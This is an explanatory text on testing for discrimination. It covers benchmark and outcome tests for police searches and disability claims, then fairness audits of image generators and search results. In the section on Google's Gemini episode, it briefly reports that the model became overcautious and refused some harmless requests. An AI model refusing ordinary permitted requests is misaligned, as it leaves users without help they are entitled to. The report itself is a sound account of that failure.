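In economics and statistics, a "benchmark test" compares how often people in each group receive a decision, such as how often officers search the drivers they stop. Its main weakness is that groups may differ in ways that justify different rates, and analysts seldom have all the information that officers had. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test instead, which compares how often the decisions succeed. If searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The outcome test compares the same quantity as predictive parity.

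Infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading. Simoiu and colleagues imagine that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. This looks like bias against Black drivers, although officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

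Both tests can also be wrong at once. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests suggest that officers search red drivers on weaker evidence. That is correct if the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But the same figures could arise if blue drivers faced the lower threshold, 25% against 30% for red drivers, and officers found it easier to tell guilty from innocent drivers in the blue group.

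#### When the two tests agree

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, prove that this double failure cannot happen under a particular assumption. Let R be the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, given everything the lender knows. The lender approves anyone in group g whose R is at least t_g. D is 1 if the lender approves the loan, and Y is 1 if the applicant repays or would repay. The assumption is that P(G = A | R = r) only rises or only falls as r increases, so group A's share of the applicants at each level of R never changes direction. (The simplest version of the theorem also requires both groups to have people at every level between 0 and 1.) Then, if

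- P(D = 1 | G = A) is above zero but lower than P(D = 1 | G = B), and
- P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) is higher than P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B),

the threshold for group A must be higher than the threshold for group B. A group that receives fewer loans but repays them more often has faced a stricter standard.

The proof in Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint starts from the opposite assumption, that group A's threshold is no higher than group B's, and has two cases.

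1. If group A is at least as likely to repay overall, the assumption implies that at least as large a share of group A is above any given threshold. Lowering group A's threshold can only add approvals. Group A's approval rate therefore cannot be lower, and the benchmark test does not indicate discrimination against it.
2. If group A is less likely to repay overall, the assumption implies that its members above any given threshold are also no more likely to repay. Lowering group A's threshold adds riskier borrowers. Its repayment rate therefore cannot be higher, and the outcome test does not indicate discrimination against it.

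At least one of the two tests is right in each case, though an analyst may not know which. If both point to discrimination against group A, then group A must be facing discrimination.

The assumption is plausible when lenders find it about equally hard to judge applicants in both groups. Gaebler and Goel give an example where it fails. A lender applies the same 50% threshold to everyone, but the risks in one group are more spread out. That group gets loans less often (38% versus 50%) and repays more often (67% versus 62%), so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination.

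Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption using estimated risks for loan applicants, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by police, and law school applicants, and found that it held approximately in all four cases. In simulations based on these data, the combined test was nearly always correct or inconclusive, but the outcome test alone often indicated discrimination against the group that decision makers had favored.

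They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Discrimination in searches means applying a lower threshold to one group, so the test checks whether officers search that group more often but with less success. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel could not check their assumption directly in the California data, because officers record many details only when they conduct a search.

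#### How much outside data the test still needs

For searches, the combined test doesn't require an estimate of who lives in a city or drives on its roads, because the pool is everyone police stopped, which the agency can count from its own records. But that pool depends on officers' earlier decisions about whom to stop.

| | Minority drivers | White drivers | Minority drivers, after 200 baseless stops |
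|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Searched | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) | 40 (10%) |
| Searches that find contraband | 8 (20%) | 9 (30%) | 8 (20%) |

At first, officers search minority drivers more often and with less success, so the test indicates discrimination. If the officers then stop 200 more minority drivers for no good reason and search none of them, their search rate falls below the rate for white drivers, and the additional mistreatment hides the original bias by making the test inconclusive.

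Gaebler and Goel apply their test to searches rather than stops partly because the pool of people who could be stopped is unclear. It could be residents or the daytime population, perhaps weighted by how long people spend outdoors. Assessing whether police stop the right people therefore still requires an outside benchmark.

The test also needs accurate data on outcomes. A search usually reveals whether someone was carrying contraband, but an arrest record is a less reliable guide to whether someone reoffended. Suppose a biased judge releases Black defendants only when they pose very little risk, so that 10% of those released reoffend, compared with 20% of released white defendants. If police catch 80% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the white ones, the recorded reoffending rate is 8% in both groups. The outcome test then shows no difference, and the combined test is inconclusive.

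Even with accurate outcomes, the test often misses modest discrimination when base rates differ widely. It would be inconclusive on ProPublica's counts, because COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often and the Black defendants it flagged were also slightly more likely to be rearrested. The test also doesn't measure how much discrimination there is. It can provide evidence of unequal thresholds, but it cannot show what a group's share of those flagged would be if flags matched reality.

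### Disability claims and applicants' true condition

Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, stress the value of independent data on people's true condition. They studied applicants for US disability benefits, using a University of Michigan survey of older Americans linked to Social Security Administration records. The agency denied 65% of the women and 54% of the men. The study counted applicants as disabled if they reported a lasting health problem that kept them from doing any work. By this measure, 51% of the women and 44% of the men were disabled, so the agency denied women more often even though they reported disability more often.

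The survey covers everyone who applied, including people the agency turned down, whereas lenders' records show repayment only for people who received loans. Low and Pistaferri used health, work and application data to estimate each applicant's probability of being disabled, and found the threshold that would produce the actual denial rate for each sex. The threshold was 0.12 higher for women than for men. Women were also about 12 percentage points more likely to be denied than men with the same estimated probability. When applicants asked for reconsideration, the gap in thresholds was 0.05 and could have been due to chance.

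An outcome test could have made the agency look biased against women when it was not. The test would compare how many rejected women and men later worked, on the theory that a stricter standard for women would leave more disabled women among those rejected. But fewer rejected women will also find jobs if employers discriminate against them.

Low and Pistaferri also argue that an outcome test can miss discrimination even when both sexes have the same distribution of estimated risk. In their numerical example, the agency uses thresholds of 0.5 for women and 0.41 for men, yet 57% of rejected applicants of each sex are able to work. However, the agency's estimates in this example are badly wrong. Under the distributions Low and Pistaferri specify, an applicant whom the agency considers 5% likely to be disabled actually has about a 77% chance of being disabled. With accurate estimates and identical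 distributions, a higher threshold for women would always mean that a larger share of rejected women than of rejected men were disabled, and the outcome test would detect it. The example shows that inaccurate estimates can hide discrimination from an outcome test, but it does not contradict Gaebler and Goel's theorem, which defines R as the true probability given the available information.

The evidence about the agency depends on how much one trusts the survey. The survey is independent of the agency but not of the applicants, who may overstate their condition to explain why they are not working. If women describe a given condition as disabling more readily than men do, the estimated gap in thresholds is too large. Low and Pistaferri report similar results from earlier work that adjusted for differences in how people describe disability. People who reported a disability did have more hospital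 stays and higher death rates. The estimate also assumes that the data include what the agency's examiners knew.

Expert assessments can provide a more objective benchmark. In a study published in 1969, Nagi sent a team of five experts, including a doctor and a psychologist, to interview 2,454 applicants. The team judged each person independently of the agency's decision. Low and Pistaferri note that assessing every applicant this way would cost too much, but an audit would need only a sample.

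## Group proportions in generated images and search results

Auditors mostly judge the fairness of image generators by group proportions alone. They generate many images from one prompt, such as "a lawyer", count how often each group appears and compare the counts with a reference. Calibration and error rates don't apply because the people in the images don't exist and auditors have no outcomes to check, whereas a court can wait two years to see whether a defendant reoffends. Image searches pose a similar problem, because no record shows which lawyers ought to appear on the first page of results.

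### Equal shares or real-world shares

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and finds two main targets for proportions: a uniform target, where every group appears equally often, and a proportional target, where the groups' shares match real-world statistics, such as the makeup of a profession. As with group proportions among the people a risk tool flags, both targets need a moral justification, and the proportional one also needs a trustworthy measurement of the real-world shares.

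The same images can pass one test and fail the other. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites American Bar Association figures showing that about 5% of US lawyers are Black. Suppose an auditor sorts images of lawyers into four groups (Black, white, Asian and Hispanic) and accepts a group's share if it is up to a fifth above or below its target. The table shows the results for the share of Black lawyers.

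| | Uniform target (25%) | Real-world target (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black lawyers allowed in 100 images | 20 to 30 | 4 to 6 |
| Generator that produces 5 | Fails | Passes |
| Generator that produces 25 | Passes | Fails |

The uniform target also depends on which groups are counted. FairFace, a face classifier that several of these studies use, has seven racial categories, including separate ones for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people. With seven groups, an equal share is 14%, so the generator that produces 25 Black lawyers would fail that test too.

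Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend their choice of target. Many also report how far a generator is from the target without saying how large a gap would be acceptable. Any limit needs to allow for chance variation in small samples. A generator with a 5% chance of depicting a lawyer as Black would produce 4 to 6 Black lawyers in only about half of all batches of 100 lawyer images.

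### What the audits found

One possible reference is the model's training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training images with their share in its output, using four prompts for each occupation. Women made up 21% of engineers in the training images but at most 11% in the output. They made up 29% of attorneys in the training images and between 12% and 68% in the output, so whether they were underrepresented or overrepresented relative to the training data depended on the prompt.

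*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared the output of two early image generators with US labor statistics. Three people labeled each of 50 images per occupation. The share of women was within 5% of the official figure for only 8 of 43 occupations with DALL-E 2, and for 7 with Stable Diffusion. Chance alone could not explain so many misses, even with a sample as small as 50 images. The generated shares broadly followed the official ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, but were often extreme. DALL-E 2 produced almost no women for "CEO" or "computer programmer."

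Image search had a milder version of the same problem. Naik and Nushi cite a study that used 2015 labor statistics and found that women would make up about 45% of the image results for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. They consider the generators a step backward from search.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFELM*, tested nine image generators. Their measure of bias is

**b = (1/Z) × Σ |n_g/N − p_g|**

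where n_g is the number of images showing group g, N is the total number of images and p_g is the group's expected share. Z is the largest value the sum could have, so b runs from 0 to 1. They say that p_g could come from official statistics, but they assume equal shares. With two groups, b is then twice the distance from 50%. DALL-E 3 had the lowest score for gender, 0.36, which is equivalent to a split of 68% to 32%. The average across all nine models was 0.64, equivalent to 82% to 18%. Jin and colleagues call a model fair if b is below 0.2, and none of the nine met that limit for either gender or skin tone.

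The assumption of a uniform target matters a great deal for some prompts. Most of the models mainly produced men for "a convict," which counts as bias under that assumption, even though most prisoners are men. Training a model to produce more varied images can also move them further from real-world proportions. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trained a model this way, and its 16 images of a bookkeeper went from 3 men and 13 women to 9 men and 7 women. In a country where 80% of bookkeepers are women, the original images would be more accurate.

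#### Distances from census data

Mucher and colleagues compared three generators with US Census data. They wrote 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images from each prompt. They then calculated the total variation distance between the racial makeup of the images, P, and that of the census group, Q:

**TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|**

The sum runs over the racial categories. The distance is the share of images that would have to show someone of a different race for the two sets of proportions to match. A distance of 0.31, for example, means that 31 images in 100 would have to change.

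| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

A single distance does not show which groups are underrepresented. Imagen 4 Fast scored about as well as Flux Schnell overall, but it never reached the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5%.

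These averages are also a poor guide to everyday use. Mucher and colleagues chose occupations, places and surnames that were especially common in particular racial groups, and they tested fast, cheap versions of the models. The labels for Hispanic people were unreliable. The reference figures cover only the United States. Mucher and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's images, which were furthest from those figures, were closer to the makeup of the world population, in which Asian people are much more common.

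*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used the world population as its reference, with a white share of about 11%. Three of the eight models it audited produced white faces more than 80% of the time. A generator that matched the US population would also miss this reference by a wide margin. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used German employment statistics and also asked people to judge the images for bias. The standard measures agreed only partly with people's judgments, so a generator that is close to its reference may still seem biased to the people who use it.

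Even without outside statistics, auditors can compare a model's outputs across different prompts. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven image generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on emergencies and on similar scenes without an emergency. The average bias score, measured against equal shares, rose from 13.8 in the ordinary scenes to 22.1 in the emergencies, where most of the people in crisis and most of the nearest bystanders were men. Adding an emergency therefore changes who appears, but deciding whether the change is inaccurate would still require data on real emergencies.

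### Overlapping groups and historical context

A generator can have the right share of women and the right share of Black people but still leave out Black women. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, use a measure that covers such combinations:

**MPR(C, G_q, R) = sup over c in C of |E[c(X_g)] − E[c(X_r)]|**

Here X_g is an image generated from prompt q, G_q is the distribution of such images, and X_r is an image drawn from the reference R. C is a set of functions that sort images into groups. In the simplest case, a function c equals 1 if the person in the image belongs to a group and 0 otherwise, so its average is that group's share of the images. "Sup" (supremum) means the largest gap.

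Suppose a generator produces 50 white men and 50 Black women for "CEO," and the reference has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. If the comparison covers only sex and race separately, every gap is zero. If it also covers combinations of the two, the largest gap is 25 percentage points. Adding more characteristics would expose more gaps, but there are soon too many combinations to measure with a realistic number of images.

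Jung and colleagues found that correcting the balance of one characteristic often leaves others unbalanced. FairDiffusion, a method that adjusts gender, reduced the average gap for gender across several occupations from 1.18 to 0.27, on a measure that can exceed 1. When the measure also included age and race, the gap fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

The measure works with any reference, so auditors can choose one that suits the prompt. Jung and colleagues tried this with the programmers of ENIAC, an early computer programmed by six women. FairDiffusion's images had a gap of 0.03 from equal numbers of men and women, but 0.32 from a reference meant to reflect the history, which came from the top 100 Google Images results. They describe this reference as women-only, but if it were, an evenly split set of images should have had a gap of at least 0.5. Either the search results included a fair number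 of men or the classifier mislabeled some women. A list of the six programmers would have been a better benchmark than the output of another ranking system.

#### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, which then produced inaccurate pictures, including some of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world might want one when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

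Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the offensive and biased responses were "completely unacceptable." The episode is good evidence against applying one target to every prompt, but weak evidence against variety when a prompt leaves the person's identity open.

### Letting users declare a target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose that users choose the target proportions and that the system record them. A user can ask for equal shares, real-world statistics or some other mix. If the user wants statistics, a language model looks for them and reports its sources and confidence. In one example, its figures for doctors were 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and generates images in those proportions.

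When there are no reliable statistics for a description, such as "a smiling person," the system aims for equal shares of six skin types. It does the same for "a person with a criminal record." Arrest records exist, but Nizam and Davis consider them an unsuitable target because arrests partly reflect how police operate.

With a uniform target, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30% of the images for high-status occupations. Simpler methods can overshoot. Nizam and Davis tested one, EntiGen, which produced dark skin in 77% to 93% of images when the target was a third. They think this happened because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin has a stronger effect.

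Logging a target is better than hiding it because critics then have something definite to dispute. But the logged target is only as good as the statistics the language model finds. Nizam and Davis measure only skin tone, so when a target comes from racial statistics, they cannot check whether the images match it. They acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a group on purpose.

### Assigning race and gender to invented faces

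All such comparisons require someone to assign each face to a group. Real people can say how they identify, but a label for a generated face can only record how it looks to an observer. Nizam and Davis avoid racial labels in their evaluation for this reason, although lighting can also distort measurements of skin tone.

Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label race and checked its labels for 300 images against those of two team members. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two people's agreement was 0.786 with each other and averaged 0.715 with Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was 0.463, and most of the disagreements were about whether someone looked Hispanic or white.

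*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Three classifiers labeled 1,832 faces generated from prompts that specified race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women," and their agreement was 0.94 for both. However, this check takes the prompt as the correct label, and generators do not always follow prompts. In Naik and Nushi's older tests, at least 9% of DALL-E 2's images for "black mail carrier" showed white people. Faces may also be easier to classify when the prompt names a race.

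The way groups are defined can affect whether a program meets a fairness criterion, even when a right answer exists. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) studied programs that reconstruct sharp faces from blurred photos in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. One such program had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. If a program sometimes confuses South Asian and East Asian faces, it cannot get race right equally often for every group both when Asian people are counted as one group and when the two subgroups are counted separately, because turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one is an error only in the second case.

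Equal accuracy can also conflict with accurate proportions. Suppose 80% of the people in the photos are white and 20% are Black, and the program reconstructs 90% of each group as the correct race and the rest as the other race. White people then make up 72% + 2% = 74% of the reconstructions, not 80%. With these groups, only a program that never made a mistake could be equally accurate for both and preserve their proportions.

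### Whether images should mirror the world

The best argument for real-world targets is that results can only be called "skewed" relative to a reference. An auditor who has only the training data can say that a model departs from that data, but not that it misrepresents the makeup of the legal profession. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, similarly warn that comparisons of recommender systems can mislead when auditors treat training data as the truth. Their point is sound, though they work for a company that audits AI and so have a commercial interest in the outside benchmarks they recommend.

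Accuracy also matters because people learn from pictures. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the makeup of real groups. If a quarter of the lawyers in generated images were Black, some viewers might conclude that the profession was far more open than it is.

One objection is that suitable statistics are scarce. Census categories differ between countries, many prompts do not specify a country, and no one collects statistics on smiling by race. Existing statistics may also record the results of past exclusion. Naik and Nushi used labor statistics themselves, but they say that matching those statistics would not make a model fair. It would only suggest that the model does not make existing bias worse.

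Mucher and colleagues imagine a third grader who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times and sees a white man every time. Accurate proportions would not help her much, because if each image had a 5% chance of showing a Black lawyer, there would be a 74% chance that none of the six did. A uniform target of 25% would lower that chance to 18%. The proportional target therefore seems better suited to a chart or a large set of pictures that claims to depict the profession than to a child who will see only a few images.

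US law may limit who can impose either target. Mucher and colleagues warn that a public institution could be compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets, and the Constitution permits compelled speech only in narrow circumstances. They think measuring and publishing the proportions carries less legal risk.

Search results can also demean a group while showing it in the correct proportion. In September 2011, the first Google result for "black girls" was a pornographic site. Counting the people in the results by race and sex would not have revealed the problem, because the search was for Black girls. The results were harmful because they presented Black girls mainly as sexual objects. Google earns its money from advertising, so its top result was not necessarily the most reliable information about them. By August 2012, Google had changed its algorithm and pornography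 no longer led the results for that search, but searches for girls from other minorities still produced similar results.

Naik and Nushi found that both image generators they tested showed much poorer settings for "office in Ethiopia" than image search results did. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, all three generators made Black people's faces more alike than those of other groups. A generator could therefore match the census share of Black lawyers exactly and still give most of them nearly the same face.
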